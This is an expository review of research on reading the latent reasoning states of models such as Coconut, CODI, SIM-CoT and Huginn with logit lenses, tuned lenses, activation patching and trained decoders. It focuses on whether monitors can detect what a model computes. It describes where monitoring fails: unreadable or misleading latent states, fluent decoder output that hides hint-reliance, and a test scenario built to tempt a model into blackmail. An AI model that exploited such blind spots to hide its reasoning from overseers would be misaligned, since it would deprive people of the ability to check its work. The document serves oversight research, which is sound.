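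The lens's word list can leave out information the model is using, so a list with nothing suspicious in it is only limited reassurance. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of line length. No numbers appeared in the list as it did this, though they did when the researchers asked how long the line was. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised bad behaviour might also leave no trace in the list, and they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring on its own.

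All this concerns large models that write tokens in the ordinary way. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich set of word-like directions, and the most-studied latent reasoning models are far smaller.

### Latent states

A latent state $z_k$ comes from the last layer, where the unembedding is normally applied, so layer drift isn't an issue. But the model never picks a token from $z_k$. The unembedding was trained on last-layer states that had to predict the next token, whereas $z_k$ only has to be a useful input for the next step. Two vectors could be equally useful as that input even if one is close to the unembedding row for "30" and the other isn't close to any token's row.

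CODI leaves even more room for this, because its extra two-layer network could put an unreadable $z_k$ into usable form before the next step.

The logit lens's token lists often contain intermediate results, at least on arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that this may be because Coconut and CODI were trained on worked solutions. The lens might do much worse on a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, because that reasoning would be under less pressure to resemble written steps.

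A tuned lens has nothing to correct in $z_k$, but it can help with the layers below it, where the model is still computing the state. One blogger tried this in 2026 in two small experiments on a public CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. In the second, *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2*, the final answer appeared most often at the second and fourth latent steps. This held for every list length from one to ten and for every version of the tuned lens. However, a lens trained on the six latent steps failed on activations from outside those steps.

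The first experiment suggests a reason for the failure. A lens trained only on steps 1, 3 and 5 produced numbers even at a position before latent reasoning had begun, probably because it had learned that numbers are usually a good guess. Gurnee and colleagues found an extreme form of this in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. A number in a tuned lens's list may therefore come from the lens's training rather than from the hidden state.

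Surprisingly, a lens trained on ordinary text did better on the latent steps than one trained on those steps. This fits an earlier finding by Belrose and colleagues that a lens trained on a base model still worked well on a fine-tuned version. In the blogger's main example, a team of three recruits five people, and then each member recruits two more, for a total of 24. The logit lens showed the correct intermediate results, 8 and 16. The text-trained lens also showed 10, which the blogger took to be the answer. This result is hard to interpret because the 10 could be the model's mistake or something the lens added.

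The Jacobian approach may suit latent states better, since $z_k$ matters only through its effect on later positions, which a Jacobian measures. The approach would have to follow that effect through the feedback loop, which the Claude models in Gurnee and colleagues' study don't have.

### What a list of tokens leaves out

Every lens of this kind scores single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write can show up only in pieces. When Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail, the closest tokens at one position were "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, using the model's average state just before each word. Their *template lens* showed "blackmail" as a whole word, but it works only for words on a preset list and, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the model's final answer too early. Describing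 a state in full phrases requires another trained model.

Numbers cause the same problem. If the vocabulary has no token for 1,250, the list can show at most a fragment such as "125", which a monitor could mistake for a different result. For one of their tests, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept only 460 problems, partly because every number in the problem and its solution had to fit into one token. Results from such a test may overstate how well the logit lens works on problems with larger numbers.

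Even a complete number doesn't show how the model got it. The "30" in the crossword problem could stand for 10 × 3, for 15 + 15 or for a number copied from the question. An operator would help, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent states rarely yield one, and they left operators out of their search for reasoning steps. The third list for the crossword problem does include "plus", but in tenth place, below "whereas". A list also doesn't show how its entries are related. Most readers who see "spider", "legs" and "eight" will supply the connection themselves.

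The choice of $k$ matters too. A short list can miss information that the model retains. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the word the model had just read often dropped out of the top guesses but still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, and suspected that the model uses this retained information to copy rare words later. A long enough list, however, will contain almost any number one looks for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked for such chance matches by searching the same lists for the solutions to unrelated problems, and seldom found them at $k = 10$.

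The share of the probability held by the top ten tokens varies by model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested four models on arithmetic. In both Coconut models and the CODI model based on GPT-2, the top ten held at least 90% of the probability for the median problem. In the fourth, CODI based on Llama-3.2-1B, reaching that share took the top 5,000, but the researchers still used ten for consistency.

A monitor that reads only ten tokens gets much less of the lens's output when the distribution is flat. The top entries can still be right, and CODI's intermediate results often rank first among the numbers in the list. If a monitor fails on the ten-token lists that Ferreira and colleagues take from CODI on this base model, the information may have been ranked below the top ten, or in a part of the state that doesn't correspond to any token.

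## What the logit lens recovers from latent reasoning

A token list taken from a latent state can reveal reasoning only if the model uses that state in its reasoning. Whether it does depends heavily on the task.

### Whether the latent states do any work

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping test also measures how much of the latent phase a model needs before its answer stops changing. On grade-school arithmetic, the average share needed was 69% for Coconut on GPT-2, 54% for CODI on GPT-2, 38% for CODI on Llama-3.2-1B and 23% for Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B. On the logic datasets PrOntoQA and ProsQA, no latent model needed more than 4%. Models that write out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their written steps on the same logic problems.

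Latent states might still be useful when the answer stays the same, for instance by making the correct answer more probable. In one test of this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent state with the average state for that position, which removes whatever was specific to the problem. Arithmetic accuracy fell by 25 to 32 percentage points in three of the models and by 5.8 points in Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B. On the logic datasets, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

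PrOntoQA has a shortcut that may explain part of this. Each problem gives a set of rules such as "each vumpus is a brimpus" and asks whether some individual has a property. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that one can solve every problem by starting from the individual and always moving to the category that leads to the most further categories. This is roughly the category that the prompt mentions most often, so a model could learn to count mentions instead of searching.

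ProsQA has more false paths, but fine-tuned models don't seem to search there either. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) removed the latent states from four Coconut models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and accuracy fell by at most 1.0 percentage point. They also applied the logit lens at each latent step in GPT-2. If the model worked through the rules one by one, the next category on the path should rank highest at early steps and the final answer should rank highest at the end. They saw this pattern in a model that wrote out its steps. In the Coconut model, the final answer ranked highest from the start, so the lens showed only an answer the model already had.

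Latent states may not make a model more accurate, even when it depends on them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer directly, write a chain of thought or use latent steps, all from the same data. On arithmetic, the latent mode scored between 2.4 points below and 5.9 points above direct answering. Much of the advantage that earlier work credited to latent reasoning may therefore come from training on worked solutions. A monitor can still learn something from the latent states if the model relies on them, as the separately trained models do on arithmetic.

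### Searching for a known solution

Given that dependence, Dilgren and Wiegreffe asked whether the token lists for arithmetic problems contain a complete solution. Their backtracking search follows a reference solution in reverse. It looks for the final answer at the answer position, then for the two numbers that produce it, then for the numbers that produce those. Each number must appear in a top-ten list, and the inputs to a step must appear in earlier lists than its result.

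In the crossword-and-sudoku problem, the reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The search finds all of it in the lists from Coconut on GPT-2:

| Position | Numbers found in the top ten | Role in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| First latent state | 3 and 10 | inputs to 10 × 3 |
| Second | 30 | crossword time |
| Fourth | 5 and 8 | inputs to 5 × 8 |
| Fifth | 40 | sudoku time |
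| Answer | 70 | total |

This model's lists contained the reference solution for 54% of the problems it answered correctly. Many problems have several valid solutions, and accepting any known alternative raised the share to 65%. It rose to 93% when the search could also take inputs from the question.

The other three models reached 65% to 71% when the search could use numbers from the question, but only 8% to 17% when it could not. Their latent states tend to hold results, while the inputs stay in the prompt. The higher figures are the relevant ones because a monitor would usually have the prompt too. They are also easier to reach, since the search then needs to find only one intermediate number in a typical two-step problem. Coconut on GPT-2 fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems, and CODI on GPT-2 fell from 85% to 20%.

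Some of the misses come from the search. In one problem, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The model's lists contain 36, 46 and the answer, 122, but not 76, so the model may have added all three numbers at once. In another, the lists lack the intermediate result 21 but include 210 and 2100, which could be the same value in a form the search doesn't match.

To check for chance matches, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each problem's lists for five solutions borrowed from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases. However, a borrowed solution usually ends in a different answer. If the search required that answer at the answer position, as it does for reference solutions, most of them would have failed because of the answer alone, whatever their intermediate steps were.

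When a model answered incorrectly, the search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In one problem, Bailey receives a $5 allowance each week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model must find how much she started with. Coconut answered 140. Its token lists contain the correct allowance total, 40, and, lower in the list at the answer position, the correct answer, 60. It probably added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The token lists let a reader work this out instead of guessing from the answer alone.

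### Finding a solution without a reference

A monitor seldom has a reference solution. The second method of Dilgren and Wiegreffe, forward chaining, builds one from the lists and tests each step by changing the prompt:

1. Take the highest-ranked whole number in a latent state's list as the result of a step.
2. List the sums, differences, products and quotients that would give this result, using numbers from the question, from earlier results or from the list at an earlier position.
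3. Change one of the inputs in the prompt, run the model again and check whether the number in the list changes as the proposed step predicts. Do this three times.
4. Link the steps that pass into a chain that ends in the model's answer.

In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The logit lens shows 17 as the top number in the third latent state of CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. Both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10 give 17, so changing the numbers in the problem can help show which step the state reflects. Changing 22 to 23 doesn't separate them, because both steps then give 18, and the lens shows 18. With 5 changed to 6, the first step gives 16 and the second gives 18, and the lens shows 16. With 10 changed to 20, the first still gives 17 and the second gives 7, and the lens still shows 17. The step 22 − 5 therefore matches all three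 results, while 5 + 22 − 10 matches only the first.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this to their 460 problems with unique, single-token numbers. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a fully verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% is better evidence that the recovered steps are the right ones, because requiring only one test would accept 5 + 22 − 10. Coconut scored up to 49 percentage points lower on Llama-3.2-1B than on GPT-2, while the two CODI models differed by at most 8 points.

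Wrong answers yielded verified solutions far less often than correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. If so, an unreadable list would be a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. But the test also assumes that the model gets the altered problem right, so a model that is bad at a particular kind of problem will fail it even if the lens decodes its states accurately. When Izzy had 6 fewer medals, CODI correctly reached 16 but then answered 400 instead of 380.

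### Readable numbers and used numbers

Forward chaining shows that a number in the list changes with the prompt in the way a proposed step predicts. It doesn't show that the answer depends on that number, because changing the prompt changes every other activation as well. The model could calculate the answer elsewhere and leave the intermediate result in the latent state as a by-product. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the recovered solutions.

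A model whose latent positions are more readable does not necessarily depend on them more. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a version of GPT-2 with Coconut's curriculum, but replaced each fed-back state with a learned token that is the same for every problem. On arithmetic, this model's logit-lens lists contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Yet removing these positions lowered its accuracy by only 5 percentage points (from 26.4% to 21.4%), while removing CODI's lowered accuracy by 16 (from 41.8% to 25.6%).

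The same control, a model without a loop, reproduced the supposed breadth-first search on ProsQA. Like Hao and colleagues, Aswal and colleagues ended the latent phase with the word "Every" and measured how likely the model was to write each category next. Both Coconut and the control put more probability on the correct categories as the latent steps went on. When Aswal and colleagues disrupted Coconut's curriculum but kept the loop, the pattern reversed.

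These results count against using token lists as proof that the loop performs the reasoning. They are less of a problem for monitoring, because a model without a loop can still calculate an intermediate result at an extra position, where a monitor could read it. But the monitor can't infer from the list how much the answer depends on that result.

*Activation patching* tests this by copying a vector from one run of a model into another and observing the effect on the answer. In 2025, a separate research group, whose work Dilgren and Wiegreffe extended, tried it on CODI with Llama-3.2-1B. They used word problems with a fixed structure and two intermediate results, which are 8 and 16 in the problem about the team that grows from 3 people to 24. The lens showed the first result in the third latent state and the second in the fifth.

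The researchers then replaced individual states with averages taken from other problems. This didn't change accuracy when those problems had the same intermediate results. With different results, accuracy fell noticeably, but only if the replaced state was the third or fifth. The researchers also inserted a fifth state that represented a different second result. The model then gave the answer implied by the new result much more often than when they inserted a random vector. In most cases it still didn't give that answer, perhaps because the prompt continued to point to the original one.

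Decoding shows that a vector scores highly for the token "16". Patching shows that vectors can be swapped between problems that share little except an intermediate result of 16, and that swapping in a vector for another value can shift the answer in a predictable direction. The answer must therefore depend at least partly on what the vector holds.

The intermediate results in the latent states are enough to recover some correct answers, but the model normally also gets a good deal of information from the prompt. The team blurred the numbers in the prompt by averaging activations over many versions of each problem, which brought accuracy close to zero. Restoring the latent states raised it to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. States from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well, while states with different results didn't help.

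Aswal and colleagues looked for the same effect with less rigid problems. They ran a model on one problem, copied its activations into a run on another problem with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved back towards the first:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

$D$ is the distance between a run's output probabilities and those of the first problem. A score of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the original output, and 0 means they had no effect. On arithmetic, copying a single latent position had a small effect, while copying all of them together restored the output more than copying any other set of positions in Coconut and CODI. On ProsQA, copying the latent positions had no effect, which fits the early-stopping results.

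The states also shouldn't be read as consecutive reasoning steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* set one latent state at a time to zero and measured the effect on later ones. In models with written reasoning, most of the effect passed to the next step. In the latent models, it often skipped several steps. Zeroing a state changed the final answer on roughly 10% to 20% of GSM8k problems in several of the models, and less often in stronger ones. If that trend continues, individual latent states could matter less in larger models, though the largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters.

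### Problems with more steps

Word problems rarely need more than a few steps, and nobody can be sure which ones a model takes. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on a task where both the number of steps and every correct intermediate result are known. The model receives a series of numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and has to compute

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

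where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 7, 9 and 3, the intermediate result is 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14, and the answer is 14 × 3 + 1 = 43.

In problems of this length, the lens recovered the intermediate result in all six latent states, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Liang and Pan then corrupted the second input, which makes the intermediate result wrong, and copied in activations from the uncorrupted run. Copying them at the begin-of-thought marker could restore every answer, while copying the first latent state restored about 80% and the second about 70%. Copying a later state restored none, even though the lens could recover the correct result there. A monitor that read only those later states would get the correct result from activations that had little or no influence on the answer.

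With three steps, the lens found both intermediate results. With four or more, it reliably found only the last one or two, even at 31 steps. Liang and Pan raised the number of latent states to as many as 20, but this didn't help.

They attribute this to the task, which often lets the model ignore the early steps. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 can give only five different results. Ten different earlier values lead to each result, so the model no longer needs to know exactly what came before. In general, multiplying by $x$ merges earlier values in groups of size $\gcd(x, m)$, the largest number that divides both $x$ and the modulus $m$. With a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible non-zero inputs merge values in this way, so a model can often predict the answer from the last few inputs.

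If the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no non-zero input merges different values, so the answer depends on every earlier step. In this case, CODI's accuracy dropped sharply, and the lens no longer recovered even the last intermediate result. Liang and Pan saw the same contrast in a second, non-arithmetic task, where they directly controlled how much information each step discarded.

This result is mixed for monitoring. Missing steps in a token list may mean that the model found a shorter way to the answer, in which case the list is accurate. In the hardest cases, the lists became unreadable because the model largely failed to learn the task, so these cases aren't examples of a model reasoning well in states the lens can't read. But a larger model might manage the long calculation in a form the lens can't read.

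### Whether written solutions make the states readable

To test whether training on written solutions explains why the latent states are readable, Liang and Pan removed parts of CODI's training on their 31-step problems. The late intermediate results stayed readable when they removed the term that aligns the latent run's activations with those of the written run, but disappeared when they also removed the training on written solutions. At least in this small model, the latent states seem to be readable because the model was trained to write out the steps.

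Control experiments are consistent with this. When Aswal and colleagues forced a GPT-2 model trained only to write out its reasoning to process latent positions, it showed some of the same patterns, while the original GPT-2 showed almost none. They list training on written reasoning and their test setup as possible causes.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, so the models never learned ordinary language. Some never trained on written reasoning chains either. Unlike the fine-tuned models, these models depended on their latent states. Without them, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. At each intermediate step, the logit lens ranked the correct next category first and gave considerable probability to the alternatives, much as Hao and colleagues had originally proposed.

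Latent states can therefore be readable even in a model that hasn't learned from human text. But these models were trained to name the first category on the path after one latent step, the second after two, and so on. Each state had a symbol as its target, which would make it readable through the unembedding. A harder test would use a model that learned latent reasoning without intermediate targets, for instance through rewards for correct final answers.

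### Models with recurrent depth

Huginn-3.5B comes closer to that case. It has recurrent depth, as part of GPT-6 Astra reportedly does. It repeats a block of four layers, with two layers before the block and two after. After 16 repetitions, each token has passed through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers. Unlike Coconut, the model adds no new positions for its latent steps, and its loop was not trained to imitate written solutions.

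In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) read the model's states with the ordinary logit lens and with a *coda lens*, which first passes a state through the model's two final layers. These layers normally prepare the block's output for the unembedding. The two readings often disagreed. For an arithmetic problem, the logit lens gave "inc", "unity" and "friendships" after the block's fourth layer, while the coda lens gave digits for the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave general words such as "answer". Someone monitoring the model with only one lens could easily have concluded that half the states contained nothing relevant.

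Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate steps in 67 problems the model had solved, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked in stages, the 6 should rise in the list before the 7. But the intermediate result and the final answer rose together within the first few repetitions, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most problems, the two briefly changed places at about the sixth repetition, which might mean that the model was revising its answer based on the intermediate result. Lu and colleagues didn't investigate this further, and they say that latent steps could exist in a form their methods miss.

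Huginn may also have taken few reasoning steps for the logit lens to find. It got only about 19% of the simple arithmetic problems right. On GSM8k, it never reached 5% without written reasoning, however many times the block ran, but scored 25% to 38%, depending on how strictly answers were marked, when it could write out its steps. Coconut and CODI are much smaller, yet solve far more GSM8k problems without writing out their reasoning.

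*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour student project from BlueDot Impact on the same model, reports a more hopeful result. The plain logit lens was again uninformative, but a lens that included the final layers showed answers changing from wrong to right. For 732 + 359, the model's leading guess for one part of the answer was "0" until the 22nd repetition and "9" from the 23rd, which gave the correct total of 1,091. A monitor could follow this kind of improvement, but the lens doesn't reveal the calculation behind it, and the project included no patching to test whether the model used what the lens displayed.

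## A decoder trained together with the reasoning model

A lens can show which number a model is leaning towards without showing the calculation behind it. The auxiliary decoder in SIM-CoT is meant to recover the calculation as well. Wei and colleagues built it mainly to fix a problem in training, but it can also be used to read the model's reasoning.

### The collapse of latent states

The problem appeared when Wei and colleagues gave Coconut more latent states, in the hope that it would gain from extra steps as written reasoning does. Accuracy generally rose as they went from one state to four, but with five it fell to 12.5% in a failed run. (Their count treats two fed-back vectors as one state.)

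In the failed run, the states had become nearly identical. The average distance between two states was 4.21, compared with 28.34 in a five-state run that worked. The states had also drifted away from the centre of the vocabulary embeddings. The logit lens gave similar lists for different states, mostly numbers with hardly any operators.

Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of a training signal for each step. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise warns that training on the final answer alone doesn't guarantee meaningful latent states. The distances are better evidence of collapse than the missing operators, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found operators even in models that worked. The average distance rose to 32.81 with the decoder added.

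### How the decoder learns

The decoder has the same architecture as the reasoning model. Its input for step $k$ starts with $z_k$, in the place where a token embedding would normally go. The reference step from the training data follows, for example `9*2=18`, and the decoder learns to predict each of its tokens from $z_k$ and the tokens before it. It sees neither the question nor the other latent states. The step loss is

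$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} \log p_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,<t})$$

where $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of reference step $k$ and $\phi$ stands for the decoder's weights. Suppose the decoder gives the five tokens of `9*2=18` probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is 0.162, so this step adds $-\ln 0.162 \approx 1.82$ to the loss. A decoder that was certain of every token would add nothing.

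Training can lower this loss by improving the decoder or by making $z_k$ easier to decode. The reasoning model produces $z_k$, so the gradient passes through the decoder and $z_k$ into the reasoning model's weights, $\theta$. Each latent state also depends on the earlier ones, so an error in decoding step 3 can change how the model produces $z_1$ and $z_2$. The decoder therefore influences the states it later reads, which a verbaliser trained afterwards on a fixed model cannot do.

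The reasoning model also has to produce the answer $a$ to the question $x$, and a second loss covers this:

$$L_{\text{ans}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid x, z_{1:K}, a_{<t}), \qquad L = \lambda_{\text{step}} L_{\text{step}} + \lambda_{\text{ans}} L_{\text{ans}}$$

The two $\lambda$ weights set the balance between the losses. When SIM-CoT builds on CODI, it adds the step loss to CODI's existing loss terms. Ferreira and colleagues give the step loss a weight of 1, compared with 20 for the term that aligns the student's activations with the teacher's.

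The model can answer questions without the decoder, so developers normally discard it after training. SIM-CoT then runs as fast as the method it builds on. Anyone who wants to read the latent states has to keep the decoder and run it separately on each state.

### Effects on accuracy

Wei and colleagues report the following accuracy on GSM8k, in per cent:

| Base model | Latent method | Without decoder | With decoder | Explicit reasoning |
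|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

Coconut gains far more from the decoder than CODI does, which already learns from the teacher's activations. On GPT-2, Coconut with the decoder beats explicit reasoning, but on the largest model the latent method still trails it by 7.6 points.

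Some of Coconut's gain may be available without a decoder. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed only Coconut's curriculum, mixing examples from earlier stages into the later ones. This raised its accuracy on GPT-2 from 34.1% to 41.1%. Coconut may therefore be weak partly because the model forgets its earlier training.

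A larger decoder doesn't help either. When Wei and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter CODI model with a decoder of 3 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell to about 50%, below the 52.7% it reached with no decoder. They suspect that a decoder works better when it has the same origin as the reasoning model, because the two share more of their internal representation. This makes it harder to get a more capable reader by using a larger decoder.

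### Equations instead of token lists

Decoder text avoids two weaknesses of token lists. A list might contain 36, 120 and 84 without showing how they are related, whereas the decoder writes `120-36=84`. The decoder can also write numbers that take several tokens.

In one example from Wei and colleagues, about a crop of 120 watermelons, the first four latent states decode to 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21. These steps form a complete solution in the right order, so a monitor could compare them with the question line by line, much as it would with a written chain of thought.

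The published examples are tidier than the raw output because Wei and colleagues leave some latent states out of their figures. They say that the model keeps producing states after it has reached the answer, and that these merely repeat the final prediction. A monitor gets all the states and has to decide which ones matter. The extra states may not be simple repeats. In the duck-egg problem, two irrelevant equations followed the one that gave the answer.

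The decoder learns the form of its output from its training data. For arithmetic, Wei and colleagues used about 385,000 problems with solutions reduced to bare equations. A decoder trained on these will tend to write an equation whatever the state contains, and its training data has no examples of sentences like "the user suggested 18".

### Well-formed steps that explain nothing

Ferreira and colleagues also include several weaker examples. In one problem, James delivers 600 newspapers, of which 198 go to District A and 209 to District C, and the model has to find how many go to District B. The model gives the correct answer, 193 (600 − 198 − 209). The first three latent states decode to `1980-198=1710`, `198+100=278` and `2000-1533.33=166.67`. All three look like reasoning steps, but none is part of the solution and the arithmetic in each is wrong. None of the six decoded steps contains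 600, 209 or 193.

For other problems, the decoder produces a mix of useful and useless steps. In one, four students drink 1.5 quarts of tea each, 16 drink 2 quarts each, and ten quarts are left. The task is to find how many gallons there were at the start. The first two decoded steps, `16*2=32` and `6+32=38`, are correct. The next should add the remaining ten quarts to make 48, but the decoder writes `10+8=18`, and the last three steps are no better. The useless steps have the same form as the useful ones, so a reader has to solve the problem to tell them apart.

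Each prompt in these examples included the correct answer as a hint, and Ferreira and colleagues had trained their models to use such hints. If the model copied 193 from the prompt, its latent states may never have held a calculation for the decoder to recover. In that case, the six equations the decoder produced would mislead a monitor looking for copied answers.

The decoder failed almost completely on commonsense questions. Ferreira and colleagues trained SIM-CoT on ECQA, using sentences from human-written explanations as the reference steps. When asked where the US keeps its strategic gold reserve, the model answered Fort Knox, but the decoder translated its latent states as "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" and "People generally have a vacation in a house". The decoder produced the same sentences for questions about where to buy fish and about snakes on a mountain.

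The logit lens did no better on these states. Across SIM-CoT's lists for ECQA, the fragment "h" made up 11% of the entries and "b" another 9%. A list of fragments is obviously useless, but readers may mistake a fluent sentence or a neat equation for an explanation. Fine-tuning a monitor on decoder text did not improve detection of hint-reliance on either task.

### Why the text stays fluent

The step loss suggests a possible mechanism. If $z_k$ carries no information about the step, the decoder minimizes its average loss on the reference text by giving each continuation a probability that matches its frequency in the training data.

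In an invented example, half of all reference sentences begin with "People", 30% with "Houses" and 20% with "Stress". A decoder with no other information minimizes its average loss on the first word, at about 1.03, by assigning exactly these probabilities. Putting 0.98 on "People" and 0.01 on each of the others would raise the loss to about 2.31, because half the time the correct word would have a probability of only 0.01. But greedy decoding picks the most probable word, so the text always begins with "People". It then picks each later word the same way, given the words before it. The result can be a bland sentence that fits no question and may not occur in the training data.

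In general, the lowest loss a decoder can reach on step $s_k$ is

$$H(s_k \mid z_k) = H(s_k) - I(s_k; z_k)$$

$H(s_k)$ measures how unpredictable the step is without the state, and the mutual information $I(s_k; z_k)$ measures how much the state reduces that unpredictability. If the mutual information is zero, the best decoder reproduces the average distribution of steps. Its output will be fluent because the steps in that distribution are well-formed text.

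This also helps explain why commonsense questions are harder for the decoder. An arithmetic problem largely determines its steps, while many sentences could support the answer "Fort Knox". The latent state depends only on the question, so it can't reveal which sentence the annotator wrote. The training data also included only 7,598 commonsense questions, compared with about 385,000 arithmetic problems. The average explanation has about two steps, so most of the six latent states have no reference step of their own.

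None of this fully explains the decoded text about vacations. The question determines the topic, so a decoder that used the state well should at least have mentioned gold. Training was supposed to put such information into the state, and apparently it didn't. The arithmetic examples don't fit the hypothesis perfectly either. The number 198 occurs in three of the decoded newspaper steps, so some information from the problem probably reached the decoder, which then built implausible equations around it.

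During training, the decoder receives the earlier tokens of the reference step, so after `16*2=` it can learn to compute 32 itself. Correct decoded arithmetic therefore doesn't prove that the latent state contained the result.

Later designs keep the decoder from relying on the question in the same way. In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026), the model must write a reasoning step from a single latent thought without seeing the question or its accompanying image. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026), a separate decoder turns each latent state into a segment of at most eight tokens. The number of states varies with the problem, which could reduce the trouble with leftover states. Both designs still use a language model that can fill gaps with patterns learned in training.

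*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) assigns each latent position one token of a written step and trains the model's own output layer, rather than a separate decoder, to predict that token. The output layer predicts the tokens in parallel from separate positions, so no second model can continue a sentence once it has begun. But an uninformative position could still produce the most common token.

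### Zeroed, shuffled and swapped states

The hypothesis is easy to test because the decoder takes one state at a time. One can keep the reference step fixed, replace the state and see whether the loss on that step rises:

| State given to the decoder for step $k$ | What a higher loss would suggest |
|---|---|
| All zeros, or the average state | The original state helps predict the step |
| A different state from the same problem | The information is specific to that step |
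| State $k$ from a different problem | The information is specific to that problem |

If the loss stays the same in all three cases, the decoder is ignoring the state and relying on patterns it learned in training. The zero vector is the least reliable test because the decoder never saw one in training and might fail for that reason alone. Swapping states also produces text that people can read. If the decoder receives a state from the watermelon problem while the model is working on newspapers, it should mention 120 and 36. On the ECQA examples, a swap would probably leave the sentence about vacations unchanged.

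Passing these tests would show that the decoder's text depends on the state, but not that the answer depends on the information the text describes. The total loss has no term that requires the text and the answer to agree, so a state vector with 2,048 entries could hold a description that the decoder turns into text alongside other information that the model uses to answer. Ruling this out would require swapping a state inside the reasoning model and checking that the decoded step and the answer change together.

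Liang and Pan ran the part of this test that concerns the answer on their small CODI model by swapping states between problems. As in their patching experiment, swapping early states usually changed the answer, while swapping the last ones almost never did. Decoder text from the last states would therefore be no better a guide to the answer than the logit lens's lists were.

In similar tests, models that reason about images appeared to make little use of their latent states. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) replaced the latent states with noise or with a single vector shared by every problem, and the answers hardly changed. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four such models and found that each kept roughly the same accuracy under at least one uninformative replacement.

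### Whether supervision makes the states matter

Cui and colleagues asked whether training like SIM-CoT's makes a model depend more on its latent states. They class Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised because these methods constrain the latent states only indirectly during training. They class SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strongly supervised. CoLaR trains each latent state to match the average of several token representations from the written chain.

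The test adds random noise, roughly a hundred times as large as the latent state, just before the model answers. With Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8k, SIM-CoT's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 10.1%, while CODI's fell from 55.6% to 27.5%. CODI kept about half of its usual accuracy despite the noise, which suggests that it can often get from the question to the answer without relying on the latent state, and that SIM-CoT does this less.

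The difference doesn't hold everywhere. With GPT-2, CODI and SIM-CoT fell to similar accuracies, 8.9% and 7.1%. On ProsQA's logic problems with Llama, SIM-CoT kept 97.6% accuracy despite the noise, and only CoLaR's accuracy dropped sharply. Noise this large could also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to what the state contained, so retained accuracy is easier to interpret than a drop.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed models through a curriculum like Coconut's and found a similar limit. Measured faithfulness declined as latent states replaced the written steps. Supervising the latent states kept faithfulness higher late in the curriculum, but it still declined once all reasoning was latent.

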